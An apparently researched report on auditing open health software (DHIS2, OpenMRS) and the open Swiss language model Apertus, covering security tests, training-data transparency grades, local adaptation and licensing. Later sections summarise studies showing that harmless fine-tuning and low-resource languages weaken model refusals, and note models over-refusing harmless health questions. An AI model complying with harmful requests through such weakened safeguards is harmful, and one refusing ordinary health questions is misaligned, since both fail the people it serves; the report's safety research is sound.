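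The FDA's rules apply to the company and its product, not to the Swiss team or to a health ministry in Malawi that builds a tool for its own clinics. The ministry could still use the method by deciding, before the next version of Apertus arrives, which questions the model must answer correctly, who will check the answers and which mistakes would rule it out. This preparation might let it complete the tests in two weeks instead of several months.

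Sometimes a clinic cannot keep using the old version for even two weeks, because it has turned out to give dangerous advice. To avoid relying on either a known fault or an untested correction, the clinic could block the affected topic with a filter, or return to the printed guideline for that one drug, while its staff test the new version.

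## Who audits an open model

A hospital that compares two versions of Apertus on its own questions is auditing them, since someone other than the maker is examining the model against stated criteria. The hospital looks only at the model's answers, but outsiders can also examine the documents and data behind a model, the security of its code, and what happens to the people who depend on it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model with excellent documentation may still give a nurse the wrong dose, and one that answers every test question correctly may run on a server that is easy to break into.

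| What the audit examines | Who can do it | What access they need | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and data | Universities, regulators, campaign groups | The published documents, and the data itself for a real check | Research funders, regulators |
| Security of the code | Security companies, researchers, students | The code and a test copy, or the owner's permission to attack a live system | Donors, large users |
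| Behaviour | Research groups, government institutes, users with local knowledge | The weights or a hosted service, and computing | Governments, research funders, large users |
| Results in use | Health researchers, ministries | Records from the deployment and the cooperation of its staff | Ministries, health funders |

Security tests of health software have the longest public record, so they offer the best evidence on whether outsiders really examine open code.

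### Security tests of DHIS2

UNICEF was looking for software to register births and deaths, so it commissioned what became the most thorough public audit of DHIS2 from Guardian Project, a group that builds privacy tools for people at risk. During 2023 the evaluators read the source code, ran scanning tools over it, set up their own installation and attacked it.

Guardian Project's *DHIS2 Evaluation Report* (2024) lists seven findings in the source code, none of high or critical severity. They include an outdated encryption method for some system settings and a mistake in reading lists of network addresses that could lock out legitimate users. Test attacks on the running system found worse problems, some of them critical, but the evaluators traced the serious ones largely to how the server was set up rather than to the core program.

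Each ministry sets up its own server, so it can learn little about its own safety from a good report on the code. Some ministries and other users commission tests of their installations, but Guardian Project learned that the Oslo team has no direct access to the results and sees a finding only if someone asks the team to confirm it. There are good reasons for secrecy, since such a report lists ways to break in. But two countries may each pay a company to find the same fault, while a third that can't afford a test never hears of it.

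The UNICEF audit had weaknesses. The evaluators could not arrange a live demonstration with the busy Oslo team. One passage describes a scan of a different product, OpenCRVS, and is probably left over from another evaluation. The evaluators also moved the most sensitive findings to a private annex, so the public can't check whether Oslo fixed them. According to a July 2024 note, the key security issues had been dealt with, but Oslo had not yet provided a formal update. The evaluators tested version 40, which has since reached the end of its planned support.

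Earlier tests were smaller. In 2016 the hosting company BAO Systems scanned the DHIS2 core for DATIM, the reporting system of the US government's HIV programme, according to *Re: Application Security testing for DHIS 2*, a message to the software's developers. In the same thread, Greg (2016) reported only a few significant new issues, all of which required an attacker to log in first. The scan covered only the apps that DATIM used, which is reasonable for the organisation paying but leaves out other apps that the rest of the software's users may rely on.

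Three years later, students at the University of Oslo took on the job. For *The Security Risks of DHIS2*, Brandsvoll (2019) attacked version 2.30 using a standard list of the ten main risks to web applications. Some attacks worked, and the greatest risk was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another user's browser. A second student asked DHIS2 staff to score the software against about 300 security requirements. The student's summary, *A Security Assessment of DHIS2 using OWASP’s Application Security Verification Standard*, describes this as the first systematic audit of DHIS2, which was by then more than a decade old. The audit was inconclusive because the staff skipped many requirements and sometimes contradicted one another. The student suspected that developers would choose to build a popular new function over a security feature nobody had asked for.

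These audits followed no regular schedule and happened when a donor needed an answer or a student needed a thesis. According to DHIS2's *Trust Center*, the Oslo team continuously scans its code with automated tools, which catch common mistakes between audits. The page describes no programme of regular outside tests.

### How much work it takes to read OpenMRS

Thoroughly auditing public code can take a lot of work, though advocates of open source often argue that such code is safer because many people can read it. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) used four methods to test the almost four million lines of code in OpenMRS. Four graduate students worked a combined 11 months full-time and 20 months part-time. An undergraduate helped for four months, and the researchers also used coursework from a large software security class.

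They found 1,033 flaws, of which they classed 329 as more severe.

| Method | Flaws found | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan of the code | 823 | 142 |
| People exploring the running system freely | 185 | 165 |
| People following a written test plan | 37 | 32 |
| Automated attacks on the running system | 23 | 17 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the totals because some flaws turned up more than once, but the methods mostly found different ones. The code scanners found 823 flaws, and the other methods found only one of those. The scanners missed almost everything that people found by using the system. Students who just tried things out found half of the more severe flaws. An auditor who only reads the code, or only attacks the running program, will therefore miss many flaws.

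Somebody then has to fix the flaws. OpenMRS offered part of this work to students as a summer-style project. It described almost 300 distinct issues from the university, many of which needed only a one-line change, and planned to fix at most 85 of them. AI tools have probably made flaws in code much easier to find since then, but people who know the system still have to confirm each flaw and test the fix.

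OpenMRS has since had at least one professional test. In January 2025 the project announced that an outside company had found flaws affecting every OpenMRS installation. *General OpenMRS Security Advisory, January 2025*, the security vendor Averlon's copy of the notice, gives a severity of 10 out of 10 and mentions users gaining unauthorized administrator access. The company tested the newest version, but many of the faulty modules were also common in older ones.

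GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.openmrs.web/Openmrs-Web package* lists several more flaws, published a year later in 2026. One let a person read files on the server, such as those holding database passwords, without logging in. Another flaw in GitLab's database let staff who maintain the system's dictionary of medical terms take over the server and see patient data. One test was not enough, either because the company missed these flaws or because developers introduced them afterwards.

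So outsiders have read the code of both systems, but most did it for a degree or a fee. The openIMIS project, which develops insurance software, also turned to a university for testing, and a professor in Offenburg and a member of the project's coordination team supervised the test (openIMIS, 2023). In spring 2026, DHIS2's *Security Hall of Fame*, where the project thanks people who report flaws, listed four names, the most recent from June 2022, and one of the four reports concerned the project's website. The list is incomplete, since it also omits Guardian Project, but one would expect more than four names if volunteers regularly read the code of a system that 90 countries use.

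### Maturity ratings

Donors also judge shared health tools by rating their maturity. The best-known scheme is the Global Goods Maturity Model, described in the *Global Goods Guidebook* from Digital Square, which helps governments and funders choose health software. The model's three main headings cover how widely useful a tool is, how strong its community is, and how mature its software is.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Technical Assessment Report* applied this model to DHIS2 and other tools that countries might use to manage immunisation. What appears to be another copy, *Final CoP Health DPGs Assessment*, acknowledges that the assessors relied on information from the tools' makers and did not review any country's installation, which makes the assessment an audit of documents in the terms used above.

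Such a rating can still help a ministry. A tool with good manuals and an active community is more likely to have a maintainer in five years, and a ministry can't easily judge that likelihood by testing the software for a week. But the rating would not have revealed the flaws the company found in OpenMRS.

### The grades for Apertus

For AI models, the clearest example of a documents audit comes from European law. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies and institutions that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The summary is meant to let people exercise their rights, including authors and those whose personal data the makers may have used. The AI Office could begin enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026, but models on the market before the rule took effect have another year to comply.

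Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade these summaries. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which publishes the grades, and the third works at Mozilla. They split the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a specific contact address or a link to earlier versions. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much a missing answer would matter. If a section had just two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a provider that answered only the first would score 96 per cent.

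By January 2026 only five summaries were available, and the one for the first version of Apertus was the best. The lab graded it A for transparency and A+ for usefulness, and confirmed the scores in March. In August the summary for version 1.5 received a C and a C+.

| Score | What the lab asks | Version 1 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is the information unambiguous? | 85.8 | 48.7 |
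| Completeness | Is everything necessary there? | 94.4 | 52.7 |
| Consistency | Do terms and format stay the same throughout? | 100 | 100 |
| Correctness | Is the information accurate, as far as the document shows? | 98.5 | 52.3 |
| Accessibility | Is the document easy to find and use? | 100 | 66.7 |
| Comprehension | Can the intended readers understand it? | 95.6 | 58.1 |
| Transparency | The first four together | 92.9 (A) | 54.2 (C) |
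| Usefulness | The last two together | 97.1 (A+) | 61.0 (C+) |

Almost the whole fall comes from the section of the form on crawlers, which are programs that visit websites and copy what they find. Providers that collect data with crawlers must give details such as the crawler's name and the sites it visited. The Swiss team had marked this section "not applicable" for version 1, so it did not lower the score. For version 1.5, the team declared using crawlers but gave no further details, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026). The section scored 2 per cent for transparency and nothing for usefulness.

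Judging by the published scores, the crawler questions seem to carry about two-fifths of the points available to version 1.5, so one nearly empty section was enough to turn an A into a C. That section also lowered the scores in several columns, which explains why "correctness" fell even though the lab's notes list missing details and no false statements.

The AI Accountability Lab does not check the training data. According to its *Methodology*, the evaluators assume that what a provider writes is correct unless the document contradicts itself. The grades therefore measure how well the provider has filled in the form, and a provider could earn an A even if it left out an embarrassing source. The evaluators chose the scoring weights by judgement, as is normal for such schemes.

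The slip still matters. Version 1 was trained on text collections that others had already gathered. Version 1.5 also handles images, which the team downloaded from a huge number of websites, and this is probably why the crawler section now applied. The team therefore had a new kind of data to document in the busy weeks around a release. A project that was open about its first version has to do the paperwork again for each later one, and researchers get no scientific publication for doing it. However, the team could fix most of the problem in an afternoon if it kept good records of its crawlers.

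The OSAI Index assessed Apertus in September 2025, within days of its release, and confirmed that the data, weights and code were public. These are much more useful to an auditor than a summary. But the entry is for version 1 and has the same limitation as the lab's first grade. Someone who finds it today may assume it also describes version 1.5.

### Tests of what a model does

Behaviour is harder to audit than documents, because there is no complete list of things to check. EPFL and its partners, who built Apertus, report in their 2026 conference paper that it comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, and equals or beats some open-weight ones. They also filtered toxic text and personal information out of the training data. These results are useful, but a maker's own tests are not an audit, and they don't cover most of the model's languages, which the paper puts at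 about 1,800. Widely used multilingual tests cover a few dozen languages, or about 200 at most, and often measure general knowledge or reading comprehension more than safety.

If a model answers 300 medical questions in Chichewa without a dangerous mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1 per cent. After n tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At a rate of 1 per cent, a service that answers 10,000 questions a day could give 100 dangerous answers. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers without a dangerous mistake, each checked by someone who knows both medicine and the language.

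Testing for bias requires comparing groups. A tester might ask a model to assess the same rental application under a Swiss name and under an Albanian one, and count how often it advises the landlord to refuse. The tester would need nearly 700 separate applications for each group to distinguish a refusal rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent with reasonable confidence. Repeating this in German, French, Italian and Romansh would produce about 5,500 answers, or more than 90 hours of work if each answer takes a minute. A university group can do this for one question about one kind of bias, but probably not for every new release.

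The result would also apply only to the version tested. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* explains that the makers intended Apertus as a base for other people's applications, not as a Swiss ChatGPT. A company that fine-tunes it to screen tenants could add a bias the original lacks, or remove one. The harm would come from the company's version, which outsiders may have no way to test.

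Governments have begun to do some of this work together. In 2025 AI safety institutes and similar bodies from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and an AI model judge the answers. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the people. That disagreement matters because using AI as a judge is the obvious way to make such tests affordable.

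Both models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, came from companies, but the method would suit a publicly funded model very well. Each country supplies native speakers for its own language, and all the countries benefit from the results. Public institutes also have good reason to test a model that their governments have paid for and that ministries are starting to use. But an institute worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons will spend its time on the most capable models, which do not include Apertus.

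### Does openness make a model auditable?

Publishing a model's training data lets outsiders run some checks they otherwise couldn't. One is for contamination, which occurs when test questions also appear in the training data. The model may then score well because it has memorized the answers. An auditor can search the data for each test question and recalculate the score without the questions that appeared there.

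Auditors can also check whether a model has memorised its training text. The Swiss team trained Apertus with a method called Goldfish, which leaves out some of the words in each passage when calculating what the model should learn, to make it less likely to repeat passages word for word. EPFL reports that this strongly suppresses such copying. An outsider can test the claim by giving the model the first half of passages from the published data and seeing whether it produces the second. If the data were secret, the auditor would have to guess which passages to try. People can also search the published data for their own names, or count how often it describes nurses as women.

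However, 15 trillion tokens come to roughly 60 terabytes of text. Nobody can read that much, so auditors have to search it, and they find only what they think to look for. A well-equipped university can store and index the text, but most health ministries, hospitals and newspapers lack anything close to the capacity to do so, and they are the organisations most likely to notice that something is wrong.

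Auditors also cannot tell from the training data how a model will behave. The Swiss team, for example, searched its training data and found no text that explains why Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its maker. Scanning the code of OpenMRS likewise missed nearly all the flaws that people found by using the system, even though code is much easier to interpret than training data.

The usual reply is that closed models allow even less auditing, and the public summaries of training data support this. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab had found 39 summaries by early August 2026 and believed another 20 were missing. Most received a C for transparency. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and many that used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, did not say which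 version. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives a higher count of 80 summaries, with 46 models lacking one.

Apertus 1.5 scores about average. But an author who wants to know whether the Swiss team used her book can search the text data sets, while for a closed model she would have only the summary. The lab's score doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only the form.

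Open weights also make tests of behaviour easier to repeat. Two laboratories can download the same file and compare results, and a third can check their results five years later. A company that hosts a closed model can change it between tests, withdraw it, or close the account of a researcher it dislikes.

Closed models do have one advantage for auditors. The company that hosts a model has records of what people asked and how the model answered, and could let an auditor study them under strict privacy rules. Nobody has such records for all the copies of Apertus. The Swiss team doesn't know how a clinic's version answered last week, and the clinic may not have kept the answers. A study of whether patients do better would need the clinic's agreement and its patients' records whether the model was open or closed, and published training data would add almost nothing.

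Full openness therefore helps most with audits of documents and of general behaviour, the two kinds that need the least cooperation from others. Someone still has to pay for them. DHIS2 is simpler to examine than a language model and far more important to governments than Apertus is today, yet it had been fully open for more than ten years before a student carried out what they described as its first systematic audit.

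### What the Digital Public Goods review checks

The Digital Public Goods Alliance reviews products again after approving them. Its register entry, *District Health Information System 2 (DHIS 2)*, includes a public log of the reviews. DHIS2 has been on the register since November 2020, and reviewers approved it again in December 2022, October 2023 and January 2025. The last gap was almost 15 months, longer than the year the rules allow.

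At each review, the applicant fills in a form, a first reviewer passes or fails each of the standard's indicators, and a second reviewer makes the decision. In January 2025, the second reviewer took 67 seconds to open DHIS2's application, pass every item and approve it. The log records only clicks, so the reviewer may have studied the material beforehand, but the speed suggests that the yearly review is mainly a check that nothing important on the form has changed.

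Privacy and security show the limits of such a check. In the entry, the Oslo team says that DHIS2 comes with tools and guidelines for protecting data, and that each organisation running the software is responsible for following them. The reviewers accepted this statement, which is accurate. They do not attack the software or visit a ministry, so they would not find the server problems that Guardian Project found in its test. An AI system would get the same kind of review, with more documents about its data, risks and monitoring. Reviewers could confirm that its makers had described a test for bias, but they would not run one themselves.

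The Oslo team reapplied on 14 January 2026, and the first reviewer passed everything the next day. By November the log still showed no final decision. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DHIS2 Verified* (2020), the certificate a ministry might check before choosing the software, dates the last review to January 2025 and leaves "Valid until" blank.

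## Who governs local adaptation

The Digital Public Goods review covers DHIS2 as Oslo publishes it, but no clinic uses it in that form because a new installation doesn't include any country's districts, vaccines or reporting forms. Whoever adds them takes on responsibility for part of the result. If a ministry's form has no box for stillbirths, the national figures will be wrong even though Oslo's code works perfectly. A ministry that adapts an open model to its own language and guidelines also takes on part of the responsibility, but the shared and local parts of a model are much harder to tell apart.

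### The shared core and the local layers of DHIS2

DHIS2 has three layers, according to the University of Oslo's *DHIS2 Overview*. The core should work for everyone and need little attention from users. Oslo's developers write the core and the second layer, the apps that come with it. The third layer is custom apps, which anyone else can write, for example to meet the needs of one district or clinic. Ministries also adapt the system through its settings, which hold their forms, indicators and lists of clinics.

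This division keeps upgrades possible. A new version replaces the core's code but leaves a ministry's forms and data in its database. Custom apps exchange data with the core through an interface, which is a published list of requests that the core can handle. As long as Oslo keeps the interface stable, an app written for one version works with the next. Oslo does not always keep it stable, and broken apps are one reason ministries put off upgrades. But the division usually makes clear who has to fix a problem. Oslo corrects the core, an app's developers correct the app, and the ministry corrects its forms.

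Deciding what belongs in the core is harder. *Digital Public Goods Platforms for Development* (Nicholson et al., 2022) describes three paradoxes that arose as DHIS2 spread. First, new functions for users worldwide can work against users in a particular place. A nurse who needs one vaccination form, for instance, may have to find it among options that other countries asked for. Second, donors take a global view, so a team that responds to them may not hear users in remote clinics. Third, developers remove local details so that the software can work anywhere, and somebody later has to put them back so that it works in each place.

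Nicholson and colleagues argue that these conflicts make it harder for DHIS2 to be a public good in the economists' sense. Anyone can download the software, but a clinic that needs changes it cannot make is in effect excluded.

### When a country changes the core

When Ethiopia's health ministry introduced DHIS2 nationwide in 2017, its developers forked the core, meaning they copied the code and changed it, to support the Ethiopian calendar. That calendar has twelve months of 30 days and a thirteenth of five or six, so a monthly malaria report covers different days in Ethiopia than in Kenya. An add-on app would have been a poor fit because dates affect almost every form and chart. The developers also adapted the fiscal year, the data entry screens and the reports.

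The ministry then had to carry these changes into every version it moved to. It upgraded in 2019, 2022 and 2024, skipping five major versions between the first two upgrades. The early upgrades were slow and expensive because few local developers knew the code, according to *Open Generification in DHIS2 Ver. Upgrade Ethiopia*, a study by Birkinesh W/Yohannes of HISP Ethiopia. Upgrading became much quicker and cheaper once the shared core included part of the Ethiopian calendar. Ethiopia has trained more than 7,000 health workers to use the system, according to the study's poster on DHIS2's forum, but was still only planning to train local staff to work on the core.

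India's developers had a similar problem. *Brief info on Indian source code organization*, a message to DHIS2's developers, explains that they had written 18 modules of their own and had to merge them with the global release to get bug fixes, mapping functions and an upgrade of the underlying web software. Their plan left ten days between finishing the code and releasing it. With such cases in mind, experienced users tell newcomers not to modify the core. In the forum thread *Can I develop a custom DHIS2 version that can work across different*, one of them recommends using DHIS2 to store data and building everything else alongside it.

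Local work can also become part of the shared product. In late 2020, Sri Lanka's health ministry and HISP group set up DHIS2 to register the entire adult population for Covid vaccination, and had it ready when the first doses arrived in January 2021. According to *digital public goods in times of crises*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, they shared their set-up, and it contributed to the immunisation package that other countries can install.

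When local code moves into the core, responsibility for maintaining it moves too. While Ethiopia kept its own calendar code, its ministry had to repair it. Oslo has to maintain whatever part of the calendar is in the core through every future version, mainly for Ethiopia's benefit. It could not do as much for every country that asks.

### Adapting a model with or without changing its weights

Suppose a health ministry wants Apertus to answer nurses' questions in Chichewa according to the national malaria guideline. The ministry can give the model standing instructions, let it search documents, or fine-tune it.

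| Method | What the ministry changes | After an update of the shared model | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Text that accompanies every question | Keep the text and test again | Tone, limits, when to refer a patient |
| Document retrieval | A store of documents and the program that searches it | Keep the store and test again | Facts that change, such as drug doses |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Repeat the training and test again | Languages, style, specialised skills |

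Instructions and retrieval come closest to the local layers of DHIS2. The ministry might instruct the model to answer only from the guideline and to refer pregnant women to a clinician. A search program finds the relevant pages and adds them to each question. When the guideline changes, the ministry replaces the document. EPFL reports that Apertus 1.5 can take in 262,144 tokens at once. That is several hundred pages of English, so a short guideline could be included in full.

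Both methods depend on what the model can already do. If it processes Chichewa poorly, it will misinterpret the question and perhaps the guideline. It may also fail to follow an instruction, or the search program may pick the wrong page, as happened in Liip's test with Zurich's population.

Fine-tuning can improve the model's Chichewa, but it gives up the clear boundary. One cheap and popular method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), seems at first to preserve it. A model's weights form large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original table W as it is, trains two much smaller tables, B and A, and adds their product:

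W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together contain 131,072, less than one per cent as many. The ministry can keep A and B in a separate file and switch them off at any time, much like a DHIS2 app.

However, a DHIS2 app that prints vaccination cards does not change how the core counts malaria cases, whereas the numbers in BA affect every answer the model gives, including those on subjects the ministry never considered. They also fit only the weights they were trained with, which is one reason people have to rebuild derivatives after an update. LoRA keeps the two sets of numbers in separate files, but both affect the model's answers. If the adapted model gives a dangerous answer, neither the Swiss team nor the ministry can be sure whose numbers caused it without testing both versions.

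### Ticino, SEA-LION and MeditronFO

Among the more than a hundred Apertus derivatives that Swissinfo reported, three of the better-documented ones show how differently people can divide responsibility.

The canton of Ticino has the simplest arrangement. The local company Artificialy fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model to translate official documents, using large collections of text, then more carefully chosen ones, and finally manual translations and human feedback. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that fine-tuning raised the small model's score on the company's own benchmark from 90 to 94 per cent. The larger Apertus model scored 92 without fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4. The canton runs the tool in its own data centre and planned to have about 100 employees test it first.

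If the tool mistranslates a date in a residence application, the migration office knows which company to call, and the company knows which data it used. This use of a language model is easier to supervise than most, because the task is narrow and an employee who reads both languages can check the result. Local adaptation has also reduced one risk here, since staff no longer have to remove names from documents before using an online translator.

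SEA-LION involves a longer chain of organizations. AI Singapore, with money from Singapore's National Research Foundation, trained the smaller Apertus 1.0 model on about 6.4 million pairs of instructions and answers, according to AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026). The resulting model covers seven languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Thai, and AI Singapore published the training data. It has also built versions of SEA-LION on Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

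AI Singapore leaves safety largely to the developers who use its models. The download page for a sister model, AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4 8B VL*, states that the model "has not been aligned for safety", tells developers to do their own safety fine-tuning, and disclaims liability. *Apertus SEA LION v4 8B IT* (2026), a description by the hosting company Featherless AI, gives the same warning about the Apertus version. AI Singapore has also released separate safety filters for the region, as GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports, but developers have to choose to install them.

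Some users can do this work. Researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, compared three ways of training an earlier SEA-LION model to produce less toxic text in Singlish, the local form of English (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025, *Safe at the Margins*). But a small company in Yangon that wants a Burmese chatbot probably has no such team.

MeditronFO, first published in May 2026, is a method for adapting open models for medicine. The EPFL laboratory that developed it applied it to five fully open models (two sizes each of Apertus and EuroLLM, and one OLMo) and, for comparison, to Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The training material includes questions that another AI model wrote from clinical guidelines. The current version of *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of full-text guidelines as 14,192, while the download page (EPFLiGHT,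 *Apertus-70B-MeditronFO*) still gives 46,469, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

Four clinicians rewrote the instructions for generating the questions. The draft told the AI model to avoid outdated treatments, but the clinicians narrowed this rule because a treatment that a Swiss hospital has abandoned may be the best one available in a poorly supplied clinic. This change illustrates the paradox that Nicholson and colleagues describe. The clinicians also removed wording that assumed an American setting.

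Adaptation raised the larger Apertus model's average score on five medical tests from 48.35 to 54.56 per cent. Google's medical model, MedGemma, scored 63.75. On a test of open-ended answers, the adapted Apertus improved from 39.4 to 49.3 per cent, but it also wrote longer answers. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 9.9 points to 4.6.

The medical training also lowered scores on a standard test of following instructions by between 17.6 and 31.4 points for four of the six adapted models, including both sizes of Apertus. That test mostly checks simple demands about the form of an answer, so the drop does not show that the models would ignore a safety rule. But a hospital that relies on standing instructions should check carefully that its model still follows them, since fine-tuning may have made these instructions, which were supposed to stay under local control, less effective.

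Checking the training data was difficult too. A clinician who audited 60 items from an early version rejected one in six. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues changed the process in response and had two AI models check samples of the new data. The models still flagged about one item in ten. They found only three of six factual errors, so they are not reliable substitutes for a doctor.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues state that the models are not for clinical use. EPFL is preparing trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania to find out whether doctors follow or reject the AI's recommendations and how this affects patients. Such trials matter more than exam scores, especially because most existing tests are in English and assume a rich country's health system.

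### How harmless training can weaken safeguards

Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and used an AI judge to measure how often it complied. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

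The type of data made a large difference. In the main part of the experiment, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with LoRA and repeated each combination of model and data three times.

| Harmless training data | Versions made | Versions with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions and answers (two collections) | 42 | 39 |
| Programming tasks | 21 | 15 |
| Mathematics problems | 21 | 3 |
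| Medical exam questions | 21 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7 per cent of the harmful requests, while versions with weakened refusals complied with 34 to 59 per cent. When Cao and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, compliance reached 84 per cent. OLMo 2, the only fully open model in the experiment, was also the only model that became less safe after training on mathematics problems. The experiment did not include Apertus, but there is no obvious reason why it would be immune.

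Repeating the same training with a different random starting point typically changed the result by about 5 points, and once by 26. A ministry therefore cannot assume its version is safe just because another ministry trained its model the same way and had no trouble.

Cao and colleagues also found that a simple statistical test on the models' internal signals could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions. The models retained this distinction but had become less likely to refuse. Developers may therefore be able to repair a model without teaching it from scratch which requests are dangerous.

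The result for medical exam questions seems to favour projects like MeditronFO. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models for which Cao and colleagues found no such effect. Real medical models are also trained on much more than exam questions.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with 1,100 risky medical questions on subjects like overdoses and covert poisoning. Another AI model judged the answers. The standard Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions. Among medical models of the same size and family, the rates were 4.8 per cent for one, 23.9 per cent for another and 61.2 per cent for a third, UltraMedical. A hospital that chose among these models by their exam scores would not see this difference.

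Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical's training had made it safer, and that three other medical model families had become less safe, including Meditron3, a predecessor of MeditronFO. It tested how models respond when controlling a care robot, so the contradiction may come from the different tasks. *MedRiskEval* (2025) found that Microsoft's MediPhi models refused harmful requests about as often as the model they came from. Medical fine-tuning evidently does not have to weaken safeguards, but nobody can predict its effect from the label "medical" or from one general safety test.

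Even good safety tests give uncertain results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at Canada's National Research Council found that apparently trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. They also suspect that most well-meaning developers do not know they are releasing a less safe model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes reusing other people's fine-tuned models as a supply-chain risk, because an organisation may adopt one without repeating the safety training that its maker's fine-tuning disturbed.

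### Safeguards in less-used languages

Safety training relies heavily on English examples, and its effects carry over unevenly to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in a language with little training text. An earlier study, cited in *LSR* (2026), found that a common form of safety training cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in widely used languages but by only 20 per cent in less-used ones.

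*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, using requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, harmful requests produced less than 10 per cent of the signal they produced in English. The models seemed to encode what the requests meant without linking that meaning to refusal. Because these figures measure the signal and not the number of harmful answers, they do not mean that refusals fall by nine-tenths.

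Models can also be too strict in one language and too lax in another. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) put the same questions to models in 12 South Asian languages, and the safety verdicts agreed across the languages in only 12.8 per cent of cases. Some models refused harmless questions, and others gave unsafe answers. Excessive refusal is also a safety problem for a health service, because a mother who asks about her child's fever may get no advice. In health care, *CLINIC* (2025) found that medical and small open models produced only slightly more toxic output in less-used languages, so the gap between languages depends on what researchers measure.

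Refusal rates can be misleading in languages a model barely knows. A model with poor Hausa may answer a request for a poison with nonsense, which a simple test counts as safe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that refusal rates could not distinguish a safe model from one too weak in Hausa to comply. Fine-tuning a model to speak Hausa well removes this accidental protection and may also weaken its trained refusals. A ministry that does this should therefore repeat the safety tests in Hausa afterward, even if the original model passed them.

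### The Apache licence and the use policy

Two documents set the terms for using Apertus. One is the Apache 2.0 licence, under which people who pass on a changed version must state that they changed it, but need not test it. The licence also gives no warranty and excludes most liability for the model's makers.

EPFL and ETH Zurich go further in the use policy for the first release, asking users to take on responsibility under data protection law for any personal data they process with the model. Users also agree to defend and compensate the two universities if their use of Apertus leads to a legal claim. For version 1.5, Hugging Face records that a person has accepted the policy before the download starts.

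The policy may not bind everyone who receives the model. Suppose a company accepts it, downloads Apertus and passes an unchanged copy to a clinic under the Apache licence. According to one participant on the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum, the clinic then has to comply only with the licence, though the company may still be bound by the policy. This opinion is not a court ruling, but it follows from the licence's permission to share. Terms also get lost less deliberately. AI Singapore lists its Apertus version under Apache 2.0, while Featherless AI lists the same model under the MIT licence, which is also permissive but has slightly different conditions.

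The Swiss universities could close this gap by writing their rules into the licence itself, so that they apply to every later copy. Apertus would then no longer be open source in the usual sense, because an open-source licence cannot restrict what people use the product for. Another participant in the same discussion already thought the promise to compensate the universities might count as an extra restriction. Stricter terms would also do little to help a careful hospital, which mainly needs test results and someone to call.

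### When European law treats a modifier as the provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", usually the organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider too. As a rough threshold, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the modification to use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so, for example, it must summarise only the training data it added.

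Almost no adaptation of Apertus would reach this threshold. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. Apertus 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on about 5 trillion. EPFLiGHT describes the MeditronFO training material as having about 150 million tokens, one hundred-thousandth of the original amount. An outside group that trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens, as the Swiss team did for version 1.5, would still fall short.

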